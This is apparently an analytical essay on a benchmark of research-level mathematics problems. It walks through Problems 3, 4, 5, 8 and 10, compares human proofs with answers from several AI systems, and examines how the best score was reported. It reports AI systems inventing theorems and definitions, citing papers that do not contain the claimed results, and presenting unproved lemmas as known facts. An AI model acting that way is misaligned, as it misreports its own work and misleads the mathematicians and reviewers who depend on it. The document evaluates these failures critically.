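The value 1/2 is an exception because right and wrong answers are then equally likely, so the marks gained and the marks lost have the same distribution. One of the two is always at least 1/2, so the student reaches 1/2 at least half the time. The inequality also holds trivially at 0 and 1. The remaining values are those up to 1/3, where three equal questions don't violate the inequality because one right answer is enough.

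In *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, Milojević and Sudakov (2026) conjectured that the inequality holds for all of these values. They proved it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

### The human argument

The proof builds on an argument by Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz for the case *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is a whole number. Each question goes into one of *k* boxes at random. The marks in the boxes add up to 1, so at least one box holds 1/*k* or more. A box picked at random therefore holds at least 1/*k* of a mark with probability at least 1/*k*.

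But each question had a 1/*k* chance of landing in that box, independently of the others. The total in the box therefore has the same distribution as the mark of a student who gets each question right with probability 1/*k*, which proves the inequality. For other values of *p*, Alon and his co-authors had only a weaker lower bound on the probability, *p*(1 − *p*)/10, which is 0.021 at *p* = 0.3.

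Milojević and Sudakov extend the argument to fractions *p* = *r*/*k* by picking *r* of the *k* boxes. The total in the chosen boxes again behaves like the student's mark. They now need at least a fraction *r*/*k* of the possible choices to have a total of *r*/*k* or more. Subtracting 1/*k* from the total in each box gives *k* numbers that add up to zero, and the question becomes whether at least a fraction *r*/*k* of the ways to pick *r* of them give a nonnegative sum.

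According to the *Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture*, which is almost 40 years old, the answer is yes whenever *k* is at least 4*r*. The fraction can't be larger in general. If one number is *k* − 1 and all the others are −1, only the choices that include the large number have a nonnegative sum, and these are exactly *r*/*k* of all choices.

Nobody has proved the full conjecture, but Pokrovskiy proved it when *k* is more than 10⁴⁶ times *r*. The strange bound in Milojević and Sudakov's result comes from this condition. They handle irrational values of *p* by approaching them from below with fractions.

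A proof of the full conjecture would extend the result to every *p* up to 1/4. Extending it to 1/3 would need a different approach, because the same statement about sums is false when *k* is only slightly larger than 3*r*. Bier and Manickam found a counterexample in which three of the numbers are −1 and the rest are equal and add up to 3. A choice of *r* numbers then has a nonnegative sum only if it avoids all three negative numbers. When *k* is 3.1 times *r* and both are large, about 31.1% of choices do so, less than the 32.3% required.

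This doesn't produce a counterexample to the inequality about marks. With enough boxes, most are empty, so nearly all the numbers are negative and equal, the opposite of Bier and Manickam's arrangement. Milojević and Sudakov therefore propose a restricted version of the conjecture that covers only such cases and may hold for *k* almost as small as 3*r*.

The full range up to 1/3 is still open, and the two authors suspect it may be about as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. They also discuss a related conjecture that Samuels made in the 1960s, which Ling (2026) has since proved in *On Samuels' Conjecture*. Ling's theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that a random sum falls short of a target above its mean. Problem 3 needs an upper bound on the chance of falling short of the mean itself, so the theorem doesn't settle it.

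### What ProofCouncil proved on Problem 3

ProofCouncil's answer had three parts:

- The inequality fails for some choice of weights whenever *p* is between 1/3 and 1, except at 1/2.
- It holds for every choice of weights when *p* = 1/*k*, for any positive whole number *k*.
- It also holds when *p* = 2/*k*, for any whole number *k* of at least 6.

The referees thought the third part was new. Half of its values, such as 2/8 = 1/4, are already in the second part, so the new ones are 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on. The condition on *k* cannot be loosened to include the next value up, 2/5, because three equal weights break the inequality there.

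The human result, Milojević and Sudakov's theorem, applies to every *p* in an interval, but the interval is too small to matter in any actual test. ProofCouncil's result applies to values of *p* up to 1/3, with gaps between them, and neither result covers *p* = 0.3.

ProofCouncil missed a connection to the literature. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that ProofCouncil's main tool, a criterion about colourings, is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture after a trivial change of scale. If ProofCouncil had recognised this, it could have found Pokrovskiy's theorem and also obtained the human result.

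This omission was significant because Milojević and Sudakov considered spotting the connection to be the main novelty of their solution. They described the argument with the boxes as nontrivial but less important. ProofCouncil seems to have worked out most of that argument without spotting the connection. This is a surprising failure for a system with web search, especially since it had recognised that Schwartz's paper was relevant to Problem 2. One difference is that Problem 2 looks like a question about Möbius bands once one understands the notation, whereas Problem 3 does not mention sums of subsets.

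All three referees still asked only for minor revisions. They objected to the missing connection and missing citations but judged the mathematics correct and novel.

The editors' minimum grade for correct proofs doesn't fully explain the verdict, since an answer can be correct and still leave most of the question open. But if a complete answer had been required, no system could have passed without settling a conjecture that Milojević and Sudakov considered very hard. It seems fair to pass an answer that proves something new and covers values the human solution doesn't, though "solved" means less here than it does on the other problems. The referees were unanimous, so this doesn't look like one of the borderline grades that Scientific American reported.

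### How the other systems failed on Problem 3

Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to settle the whole range up to 1/3. Both planned to compare an arbitrary set of weights with equal weights. With equal weights, the student's mark depends only on the number of right answers. That number follows the *binomial distribution*, and mathematicians have studied in detail how likely it is to reach its mean.

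The plan needs two lemmas, one to justify the comparison with equal weights and one to give a good enough estimate for the binomial distribution. Each system presented both lemmas as consequences of papers it cited, but the referees couldn't find either statement in those papers, and neither system proved the lemmas itself.

Moonshot's comparison lemma was false, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited its version as a known result, but it would have been a major theorem if anyone had proved it. Even a slightly weaker form, with "greater than or equal to" in place of "greater than", would imply a version of an open conjecture by Csóka. The referees thought that conjecture was probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture.

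The rest of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's argument for this range was straightforward and appeared correct. Moonshot also correctly showed that the inequality fails for every *p* above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Both systems' answers may be right, since Milojević and Sudakov conjecture the same thing. But without the two lemmas, neither system had a proof for the range that makes the problem hard, while ProofCouncil proved the smaller result it claimed.

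Momus proved the case *p* = 1/*k* by reproducing the argument of Alon and his co-authors without citing them. It then conjectured that 0 and the fractions 1/*k* are the only values that work for all weights. ProofCouncil's result for 2/7 disproves this, and so does the human theorem, which covers every *p* below 10⁻⁴⁶, including values not of the form 1/*k*. Both referees rejected Momus's answer, which would have contained nothing new even without the false conjecture.

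### Problem 5: a random string with a push at zero

The *heat equation* describes how heat spreads along a rod, with hot spots cooling and cold spots warming up. Problem 5 concerns a version with random forcing:

∂*u*/∂*t* = ½ ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + δ₀(*u*) + noise.

It may help to picture *u*(*x*, *t*) as the height of a flexible string at position *x* and time *t*. The string runs from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, and both ends stay at height zero. Three things move it:

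- The first term on the right smooths out bumps, as in the ordinary heat equation.
- The noise is *space-time white noise*, which gives the string random kicks that are independent from place to place and from moment to moment.
- The middle term is the *drift*, a systematic push. Here it pushes the string upwards, but only where the height is exactly zero.

The symbol δ₀ stands for the *Dirac delta function*, which is zero everywhere except at 0, where it is infinitely concentrated with a total strength of 1. Since it isn't a function in the ordinary sense, one way to make sense of the equation is to replace δ₀ with a bell curve of total area 1 and let the curve get narrower and narrower.

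Bounebache and Zambotti introduced this kind of equation in *A skew stochastic heat equation* (2011). In *Well-posedness of stochastic heat equation with distributional drift* (2023), Athreya, Butkovsky and colleagues proved that it has a unique solution from a given starting shape. They note that the equation matters for random models of interfaces, the boundaries between two substances or phases. The First Proof version let solvers assume that the 2023 results also hold for a string with fixed ends.

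The problem asks about a different kind of uniqueness. An *invariant measure* is a probability distribution over shapes of the string such that, if the starting shape is drawn at random from it, the shape at any later time has the same distribution.

Some random processes have more than one invariant measure. If a person wanders at random inside one of two locked rooms, each room has its own invariant measure, and any mixture of the two is also invariant. The long-run behaviour then depends on which room the person starts in. A process with only one invariant measure can't be split into separate parts like this.

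Bounebache and Zambotti had already found one invariant measure for their equation. It is a *Gibbs measure*, which weights each shape according to an energy, and it gives more weight to shapes that are above zero for more of their length. The task in Problem 5 was to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one invariant measure, and the statement is true.

### The human route on Problem 5

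A standard way to prove uniqueness is to establish the *strong Feller property*. Roughly, this means that if two strings start with nearly the same shape, at any later time they have nearly the same probability of being in any given set of shapes. Mattingly, who co-wrote the problem, notes that Bounebache and Zambotti thought this property was out of reach for their equation.

Another standard tool is *Girsanov's theorem*, which describes how adding a drift to a noisy process changes the probabilities of its paths. The size of the change depends on the square of the drift, and the delta function is too concentrated to square. If a bell curve with variance 1/*n* replaces it, the area under the squared curve grows in proportion to √*n*, so the theorem's bound gets worse without limit as the curve narrows.

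Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti instead used the *asymptotic* strong Feller property, a weaker condition that requires this kind of smoothing only in the long run. Even then, they needed unusual estimates to deal with the drift. Mattingly thought the proof depended on the right mix of people, because some had the idea for proving uniqueness and others knew how to get the estimates.

### ProofCouncil's route on Problem 5

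ProofCouncil's proof has four steps.

1. **Control the drift.** ProofCouncil used Lê's *stochastic sewing lemma*, a tool for adding up an effect over time when its strength at a single instant makes no sense. The method splits time into short intervals and approximates the effect on each one. If the errors are small enough, and even smaller on average given the noise so far, the lemma guarantees that the pieces add up to a well-defined total and limits its size. ProofCouncil had to choose the approximations carefully so that they met these conditions.

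2. **Compare the string with one that has no push.** The first step showed that the drift was, in a suitable sense, a small perturbation. ProofCouncil could then use Girsanov's theorem to bound the *relative entropy*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

3. **Deduce absolute continuity.** One distribution is *absolutely continuous* with respect to another if every event with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first. Without the push, the equation has a well-understood invariant measure, which is Gaussian (the equivalent of a bell curve for shapes). ProofCouncil showed that the distribution of the pushed string is absolutely continuous with respect to this Gaussian measure after a finite time.

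4. **Conclude that there is at most one invariant measure.** If there were two, one could find two that live on completely separate sets of shapes, like the two locked rooms. Step 3 relates the string's behaviour to a single reference measure, and a classical argument then rules out the separation.

Most of the originality is in the first step, and the last two are standard. The human authors had listed a Girsanov argument among the methods that the irregular drift seemed to block. ProofCouncil made one work by proving the sewing estimate first. The human proof also used estimates from the sewing lemma, but in a different way.

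The referees called the proof correct and novel, and considered its intermediate result somewhat stronger than the one in the human proof. Absolute continuity holds after a finite time, whereas the asymptotic strong Feller property describes only long-run behavior. The result could therefore be useful to someone studying the string at a particular time who isn't interested in invariant measures.

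All three rated the answer essentially flawless but wanted better writing, because ProofCouncil left some notation undefined and didn't explain in advance why its first lemma mattered.

ProofCouncil's answer to this problem is probably the best example of original mathematics among the passing answers in the batch, though it is a little less impressive because the system had a strong hint about which tool to try. The problem statement names the paper by Athreya, Butkovsky and colleagues, whose proofs rely on stochastic sewing. Members of ProofCouncil's council also contributed ideas on both this problem and Problem 3, according to Schmitt and colleagues. But the other three systems had the same problem statement and never obtained the estimate, and finding a new way to use a technique is much harder than following a reference to it.

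### How the other systems failed on Problem 5

Moonshot, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus all showed that an invariant measure exists. This was already known, and none of them properly credited the earlier work. Existence was also irrelevant, because the statement "there is at most one" would be true even if there were none.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro then claimed a full proof of uniqueness. The proof relied on a theorem about the *resolvent*, which averages a process's behaviour over time, with less weight on later times. The theorem gives absolute continuity with respect to an invariant measure only for almost every starting shape, but the model cited it as if it held for all of them.

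The whole argument fails because of this slip, though it would be minor in many proofs. In the example of the two locked rooms, the second room has probability zero under the first room's invariant distribution, so a fact about almost every starting point may not apply to the second room at all. Similarly, a second invariant measure for the string could be concentrated entirely on the shapes that the theorem leaves out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had itself identified the need for a result about every starting shape as the "key point", but it then cited the wrong result to meet that need.

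Moonshot derived the Gibbs measure by a standard method, finding invariant measures for the equations with bell curves and then taking a limit. It also listed conditions that would imply uniqueness, but acknowledged that it hadn't shown that the equation satisfies any of them.

Momus labeled its answer partial at the start and identified large gaps in its arguments for uniqueness and for *topological irreducibility*, which roughly means that the string can get close to any shape from any starting shape. Although Moonshot and Momus both acknowledged shortcomings in their answers, neither received a better verdict than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

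## Why did every system fail on Problems 4, 8 and 10?

No system found the main idea needed for Problem 4. On Problems 8 and 10, some systems had a sensible plan but didn't prove the hardest step. The editors rejected nine of the twelve answers to these problems and asked for major revisions to the other three.

### Problem 4: maps between four-dimensional boxes

Guth's problem involves two four-dimensional boxes, *R* with side lengths *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂ ≤ *R*₃ ≤ *R*₄ and *S* with side lengths *S*₁ ≤ *S*₂ ≤ *S*₃ ≤ *S*₄. A map sends *R* onto *S*, and the boundary of *R* to the boundary of *S*. It has *degree 1*, which means roughly that it covers *S* once, after cancelling any parts where it doubles back. The map can stretch lengths, but it can't increase the area of any two-dimensional surface, which means its *2-dilation* is at most 1.

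A thin box can cover a thicker one under these rules if it is big enough in other directions. Suppose *S* measures 1 × 1 × 100 × 100. A map that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the other three by the same factor doesn't increase any areas, and it takes a 0.1 × 10 × 1,000 × 1,000 box onto *S*.

The problem was to prove that a thin box always has to compensate in one of two ways. More precisely, there is a positive constant κ such that whenever *R*₁ ≤ κ*S*₁, at least one of these inequalities holds:

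*R*₃*R*₄ > κ*S*₃*S*₄

*R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄ > κ*S*₁*S*₂^(1/2)*S*₃^(3/2)*S*₄

The easy part is that *R* must have at least the volume of *S*, because a map that doesn't increase areas can't increase four-dimensional volume either. But the right side of the second inequality is κ√(*S*₃/*S*₂) times the volume of *S*. If *S*₃ is 10,000 times *S*₂, the right side is 100κ times the volume of *S*, so comparing volumes isn't enough to prove the inequality.

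In his proof, Guth takes a flat two-dimensional rectangle inside *S* and studies the surface in *R* that the map sends to it. The map sends the rest of *R* to the rest of *S*, which has a more interesting shape than *S* itself. Guth then maps the rest of *S* to a *wedge of spheres*, several spheres that touch at one point, and relates the 2-dilation to *rational homotopy invariants*, numbers that describe how one space wraps around another.

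This shows that any three-dimensional region bounded by that surface must have a large volume. The surface must then have a large area, much as a loop of string must be long to enclose a large field. The surfaces for parallel rectangles together fill *R*, so *R* must be large too.

Other mathematicians had already used differential forms (a tool from calculus) to connect such invariants with dilation, but the topology here was slightly different. Guth thought the main new idea was a way to distinguish his problem from an easier one, in which only part of *R* has to map onto *S*. The result took about two weeks of part-time work and came from an unpublished paper he had worked on as a postdoctoral researcher.

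ProofCouncil came closest to solving this problem. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the first half of its answer went beyond the existing literature. One referee recognised some of Guth's ideas in it, but "not the most novel idea in the solution". ProofCouncil reduced the problem to a complicated inequality and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the main result. The referees saw no reason to believe that the inequality was true or would be easier to prove than the main result. ProofCouncil generated more tokens on this problem than on any other, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failure.

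Moonshot proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Its long answer included an estimate, also in Guth's proof, of the size of the region needed to fill in a surface, but Moonshot didn't use it to prove anything. The answer ended with some possibly interesting ideas but didn't reach a conclusion. Moonshot generated 0.85 million tokens on this problem, less than half its average, so it may have stopped at the weaker theorem too early.

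All three referees noticed that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in effect assumed what it had to prove, using an invented theorem that it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's own paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*.

A referee refuted Momus's two false inequalities with a scaling argument. If both boxes become *c* times larger in every direction and the map changes to match, areas in *R* and *S* grow by the same factor, so the 2-dilation and the ratio of *R*₁ to *S*₁ stay the same. A correct inequality between the boxes must therefore hold at every scale.

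Guth's second inequality passes this test. Its left side is a product of four lengths, so it grows as *c*⁴. The right side does too, because its exponents, 1, 1/2, 3/2 and 1, add up to 4. In Momus's inequalities, the left sides grow as *c*⁴ and the right sides as *c*⁵. The right side is larger when *c* is large enough and smaller when *c* is small enough, so an inequality in either direction fails at some scale.

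Another referee gave Momus some credit because it seemed to have detected its error. But a harness built to test doubtful claims should have caught an error that a one-line calculation can expose. The technical faults in Momus's run may be partly responsible.

### Problem 8: turning a family of tropical spaces upside down

A *matroid* records which subsets of a finite set are independent, as linear independence does for vectors. Its *flats* are the subsets that contain every element that depends on them. They behave like the points, lines and planes of geometry.

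The *Fano plane*, for example, has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Its flats are the empty set, the points, the lines and the whole plane. The seven points correspond to the triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) of 0s and 1s other than (0, 0, 0). Each point (*a*, *b*, *c*) can swap places with the line of points (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which *ax* + *by* + *cz* is even, so (1, 0, 0) swaps with the line through (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

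If a point lies on a line, the swap turns the point into a line and the line into a point, and the new point lies on the new line. Mathematicians call the swap an *order-reversing involution* because it reverses every inclusion between flats and swapping twice puts everything back.

Tropical geometry studies shapes that resemble ordinary algebraic curves and surfaces but are made of flat pieces. A tropical line in the plane, for example, consists of three rays that meet at a point. Each matroid *M* has a *tropical linear space*, Trop(*M*). The *relative Dressian* of *M* is the collection of all tropical linear spaces inside Trop(*M*), ordered by inclusion. It contains one space for each flat of *M*, with larger flats corresponding to smaller spaces.

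Payne and Wang asked whether an order-reversing involution on the flats always extends to the whole relative Dressian, and the answer is yes. They divided the proof into three steps: realising that the answer is yes, constructing the map, and verifying that it always produces another tropical linear space. Their own solution uses an equivalent description of the spaces, as functions on lattices, so that they can construct the map without working directly with coordinates.

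Earlier papers had addressed closely related questions. *Tropical Incidence Relations, Polytopes, and Concordant Matroids* (2012) gave equations for when one tropical linear space contains another. *Lorentzian polynomials and the incidence geometry of tropical linear spaces* (2024) studied the relative Dressian and proved several theorems about the spaces one dimension smaller than Trop(*M*). Payne and Wang's map has to work in every dimension and exchanges small spaces with large ones.

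Moonshot got a rating of "major revisions". Two of its lemmas had major gaps or incomprehensible explanations, and some of the others had correct but confusing proofs. The referees thought an expert might be able to turn its ideas into a complete proof with substantial effort.

ProofCouncil's proof depended on the claim that one of its equations described a *flag of valuated matroids*, the algebraic counterpart of a nested chain of tropical linear spaces. It presented this as a known fact and cited two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true. They spent a long time on it and found some ideas for a proof, but agreed that completing one would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors decided to reject the proof.

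That rejection seems a little harsh compared with Moonshot's verdict, because ProofCouncil's proof had one clearly identifiable gap and the missing claim was probably true. But the referees didn't know how to fill the gap, so it is also reasonable to say the strategy wasn't clearly salvageable.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed that the crucial step followed from standard arguments, but the referees said those arguments weren't sufficient and the important books and papers it cited weren't relevant to the claim. Momus tried to prove that such an involution need not exist. Its answer contained sentences the referees couldn't parse and calculations that served no purpose.

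Payne and Wang correctly predicted that the verification would be the main difficulty, giving it a 40–50% chance of success, compared with 60–70% for the first two steps. All the systems except Momus correctly answered yes, but the main gaps in ProofCouncil's and ChatGPT's answers were in justifying their central claims.

Four failures don't show that the forecast was too optimistic. If each system had an independent 40–50% chance of a full solution, all four would fail 6–13% of the time. If the forecast instead meant a 40–50% chance of completing the verification after completing the earlier steps, each system would have a 24–35% chance of a full solution, and all four would fail 18–33% of the time. Three of the systems shared a base model, which makes them more likely to fail together.

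### Problem 10: from groups to von Neumann algebras

An *operator* is a transformation that can be thought of as an infinite matrix. A *von Neumann algebra* is a collection of operators that is closed under addition, multiplication and certain limits. Every group gives rise to one, so a theorem about groups often suggests a similar theorem about these algebras, though the proof may be much harder to transfer.

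Problem 10 is about *graph products*, which are easiest to describe for groups. A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some of them. If each vertex has a group, the graph product combines these groups into a larger one. Elements from vertices joined by an edge *commute*, which means that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. There are no other relations between the groups. When each group is the integers under addition, a graph with every possible edge gives a grid of points with integer coordinates, while a graph with no edges gives a *free group*, in which the order of multiplication matters as much as possible.

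A graph is *irreducible* if its vertices can't be split into two sets with every possible edge between them. A path of four vertices is irreducible, but a path of three isn't, because its middle vertex is a neighbour of both the others. When the vertices can be split this way, the graph product is two smaller products that commute with each other.

The task was to prove that an irreducible graph with at least three vertices gives a *properly proximal* von Neumann algebra, assuming that the algebra at each vertex satisfies a condition that excludes trivial cases. Roughly, a group is properly proximal if there is no symmetric way to average over the different ways its elements can go off to infinity. Many groups have this property, including some that act on spaces without positive curvature.

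Ding and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli had already proved the result for groups, in *Proper proximality for various families of groups* (2021). The new proof, by Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang, follows the same general strategy:

1. Choose a vertex. Because the graph is irreducible, the product can be split into two pieces that overlap only in the part coming from that vertex and its neighbours.
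2. Use the splitting to show that the whole algebra is properly proximal *relative* to these overlaps. Roughly, this means that only the overlaps could cause the property to fail.
3. Show that the possible exceptions for different vertices have nothing significant in common. The property then holds without exceptions.

The third step is more subtle. Each overlap has a *boundary piece*, a set of operators that describes where the property might fail. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Yang had to show that the projections associated with these pieces commute, and that the pieces have only the *compact operators* in common, which don't affect behaviour at infinity. They did this with a combinatorial argument about a concrete representation of graph products. Their estimate of two or three weeks for a strong graduate student included writing up the proof in full.

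ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both received major revisions. Referees thought ProofCouncil's approach was correct but that only a few experts could understand the answer. It left out an essential part of the definition of a boundary piece, and its calculations were confusing and unjustified. One referee nevertheless thought the answer might eventually be publishable.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also had a coherent strategy but didn't prove its two central lemmas. For the main technical result, it cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. A referee said that the approach works but that making it work is "by no means obvious or routine".

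Moonshot didn't answer the question, and one referee wrote that its response lacked even basic rigour. Momus invented a definition of proper proximality, so its argument had nothing to do with the problem. It justified the definition by citing a paper written before anyone had defined the concept for these algebras.

### A missing idea or unfinished details?

The ProofCouncil team made a preliminary investigation of the three unsolved problems. Schmitt told Castelvecchi that in some cases the systems lacked a critical and unexpected idea that the human solution used to close the last gap. In others, the systems had the right basic approach but failed to work out all the details.

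The article doesn't specify which problems he had in mind, but the referees' comments suggest an answer for ProofCouncil. On Problem 4 it missed Guth's most novel idea, and on Problem 10 it had the right approach but a badly incomplete proof. Problem 8 is harder to classify because ProofCouncil had one more claim to prove, and the referees couldn't quickly see how to prove it, so the proof might need another idea.

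The word "details" also understates the remaining work on Problem 10. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Yang said beforehand that the argument was an analogue of the one for groups and that carrying it out was the difficult part. A system that had the right strategy but didn't prove the central lemmas had therefore found what was mostly in the literature already and left most of the new work undone.

Schmitt's explanations also fit only about half of the twelve answers. The rest had more basic flaws. Moonshot didn't prove the required statement on Problems 4 and 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem on Problem 4, and all three of Momus's answers relied on something false.

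### Distance from published work

Williams gave Castelvecchi a different explanation. She thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in either their subject or their proof ideas, but said it was unclear whether they were harder than the others.

Problem 4 fits this explanation well. Guth used some known techniques, but his proof needed a new way to separate two similar questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found no published theorem that could do this, so it made one up.

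Problem 10 doesn't fit nearly as well, because it closely resembles Problem 2. In both cases, the problem's author had published a closely related theorem, and the solver had to adapt its proof to a new setting. Three systems did this for the Möbius bands in Problem 2, but none did it for the von Neumann algebras in Problem 10. The important difference seems to be how much of the old proof could be reused. Schwartz's plane geometry carried over almost unchanged, whereas the argument about groups needed substantial new work.

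Some of the solved problems also fit Williams's explanation poorly. Greene and McCoy thought there was little literature for Problem 6, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 used a new approach to prove a result that wasn't in the literature. Distance from published work clearly isn't the whole explanation, though Williams was describing a tendency, and ten problems are too few to test it properly.

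Closely related results in the literature may have made some mistakes more likely. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil cited a special case as if it proved the general claim. For the crucial step on all three problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave citations instead of a proof. Counting Momus's false definition on Problem 10, five of the twelve answers relied at a crucial point on a citation that didn't provide what they needed. The systems were bad at recognising when existing results weren't enough and they had to prove something themselves.

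### Later attempts

Jiang and colleagues' Ansatz harness later passed all three problems, according to its own AI verifier. They also tested four versions of the harness, each with a different component removed or replaced. All four still passed Problem 8. Two passed Problem 10, and the two that failed were those in which the workers checked their own proofs or couldn't ask for advice on strategy. None passed Problem 4, on which the full system had used 281 million tokens.

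This suggests that Problem 8 was the easiest of the three for AI systems and Problem 4 the hardest. The June results are consistent with that, since Problem 4 was the only one on which every answer was rejected. But the human solutions had been online since June.

An AI verifier's approval is weak evidence on Problem 8 in particular, because ProofCouncil's critic had accepted a flawed proof of it. Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the version whose workers checked their own proofs. The workers rejected only 3 of 831 submissions, but a fresh verifier rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

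The third batch gives better evidence of improvement because its problems were new and human experts graded the answers. First Proof reported that at least one system solved each of the ten problems.

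## Why was the best score reported as "six or seven"?

ProofCouncil's official score is six. It might have scored seven, but errors from OpenAI's API left it without an answer to Problem 6. This is probably why the score was reported as "six or seven", although Scientific American, which published the range, gave a different explanation.

### Could borderline grades explain the range?

Joseph Howlett's article in Scientific American appeared on 10 June, the day Abouzaid and colleagues presented the results in a webinar. Howlett reported that ProofCouncil solved six or seven problems, that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four to five, and that six to seven were solved by at least one system. He wrote that some answers fell on the edge of a passing grade, "thus the slight toss-up in final scores". He didn't mention that ProofCouncil submitted nothing on Problem 6.

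Changing the closest verdicts and counting again is one way to test this explanation. Each row of the table shows the count after one change to the official verdicts.

| Change | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | At least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Fail all three proofs of Problem 2 for missing credit | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Lower ProofCouncil's Problem 3 to major revisions | 5 | 5 | 6 |
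| Raise ProofCouncil's Problem 8 to major revisions | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Raise ProofCouncil's Problem 10 to minor revisions | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Credit ProofCouncil with Problem 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Leave out Problem 6 for every system | 6 | 4 | 6 |

ProofCouncil could have scored five under either of two stricter grading rules. Its answer to Problem 3 was correct but partial, so referees who insisted on a full answer would have failed it. Its proof for Problem 2 passed only because First Proof didn't fail correct proofs for missing attribution. Under both stricter rules, the score would have been four.

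A score of seven is much harder to explain than a score of six. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil itself stated that it hadn't proved the main result. On Problem 8, the referees were debating which of two failing grades to give, so their debate couldn't have affected the score.

Problem 10 is the only one where one grade higher would have made a difference. But both referees who recorded a recommendation asked for major revisions, and the solution still needed up to a week of expert repairs, so neither referee seems to have been close to passing it.

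The combined total is another reason to doubt Howlett's explanation. ProofCouncil solved six of the seven problems that at least one system solved, missing only Problem 6. If more lenient grading of Problem 4, 8 or 10 had given ProofCouncil a seventh pass, the combined total would have risen to eight. Howlett's upper figure is seven for both ProofCouncil and the combined total, which is only possible if ProofCouncil's seventh problem is Problem 6.

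Counting the three proofs of Problem 2 as failures comes closest to making the explanation fit the reported scores. It produces the "four to five" for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the "six to seven" for the combined total, but it gives ProofCouncil "five or six" instead of the reported "six or seven".

Problem 6 accounts for all three ranges. Without it, the scores are six, four and six, as in the last row of the table. With it, and assuming ProofCouncil would have solved it, they are seven, five and seven.

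This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and nobody at First Proof or Scientific American seems to have confirmed it. It fits the combined total least well, because Moonshot solved Problem 6 in its ordinary run and there was no good reason to leave that out. Howlett quotes two of the editors, Abouzaid and Williams, so the article may have combined a remark about borderline answers with a "six or seven" that was about the missing submission. Some verdicts may also have been open during the interviews, since the editors didn't finish until 8 June. But uncertainty about Problem 8 or 10 should still have led to a combined total of "seven or eight".

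### What went wrong on Problem 6?

Abouzaid and colleagues report that OpenAI's API returned a series of errors that continued past ProofCouncil's timeout. The example they print is a generic server error. Schmitt and colleagues describe repeated timeout errors and say that the system never recovered. ProofCouncil produced no output on the problem, and its log has no token count for it, so there is no unfinished draft to judge.

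The editors found it "plausible" that ProofCouncil would otherwise have received the top verdict. Their reasons were that ProofCouncil used the same base model as OpenAI's entry, which got that verdict on Problem 6, and that the referees had rated ProofCouncil at least as highly as OpenAI's entry on every other problem.

The verdicts support the second claim. Even on the seven problems where the two systems got the same verdict, the referees often favoured ProofCouncil in their comments.

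Most of this doesn't help much in predicting ProofCouncil's result on Problem 6, though. Its success on Problem 5, for example, shows that it could solve a problem ChatGPT couldn't. Its record on the problems ChatGPT could solve is more relevant. Besides Problem 6, these were Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, and ProofCouncil solved all four.

Four out of four is a good record but a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to allow for this. It adds one imaginary success and one failure to the record before calculating the success rate, which gives ProofCouncil a 5 in 6 chance, or about 83%, on Problem 6.

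That may be slightly too high, because Problem 6 seems to have been harder for AI systems than the other four. In the later runs by Jiang and colleagues, the Plain configuration passed those four but not Problem 6.

On the other hand, ProofCouncil's first draft comes from the same model at the same reasoning setting as OpenAI's entry. A revision might have damaged a correct draft, or the critics might have approved a bad one. But Moonshot is also a harness built on GPT-5.5 Pro, and its proof of Problem 6 got the top verdict. GPT-5.5 Pro also helped prove the more general theorem of Greene and colleagues, so it could evidently handle the subject.

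The token counts don't support the idea that the API failed because Problem 6 was hard. Hard problems can lead to very long calls, which have more time to fail, but ChatGPT generated about 60,000 tokens on Problem 6, the same as on Problems 3, 7 and 8. Moonshot generated 0.94 million, less than half its average. If ProofCouncil had been able to get a response, Problem 6 would probably have been one of its shorter jobs.

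ProofCouncil would probably have passed. It is harder to say whether the referees would have graded it essentially flawless, since they might have found a small error or asked for minor revisions, but either grade would have made the score seven.

No run of ProofCouncil on Problem 6 seems to have been published since, and it is now too late for a clean one. The human solution and two correct AI proofs have been online since 10 June, so a system with web search might find the answer. Even without it, a newer base model might have seen the solution in training. The last good opportunity was between the end of the run on 1 June and the referees' meeting on 4 June.

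### Why did ChatGPT get a retry?

First Proof did give ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a second attempt at Problem 6. According to a footnote in the official report, the model's answer came from this retry, and nobody recorded how long it took. The footnote gives no reason for the retry, but the obvious guess is an API failure, because ProofCouncil had trouble with the same company's API on the same problem.

The retry may also have run under slightly different conditions. On each of the other nine problems, ChatGPT's input was between 60,000 and 150,000 tokens. OpenAI's prompt and the problem statements are far shorter than that, so most of the input probably came from web searches. On Problem 6, the recorded input rounds to zero, which means fewer than 5,000 tokens. Either the model didn't search the web or the log is incomplete. If it didn't search, the correct proof is more impressive because the model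 had less help.

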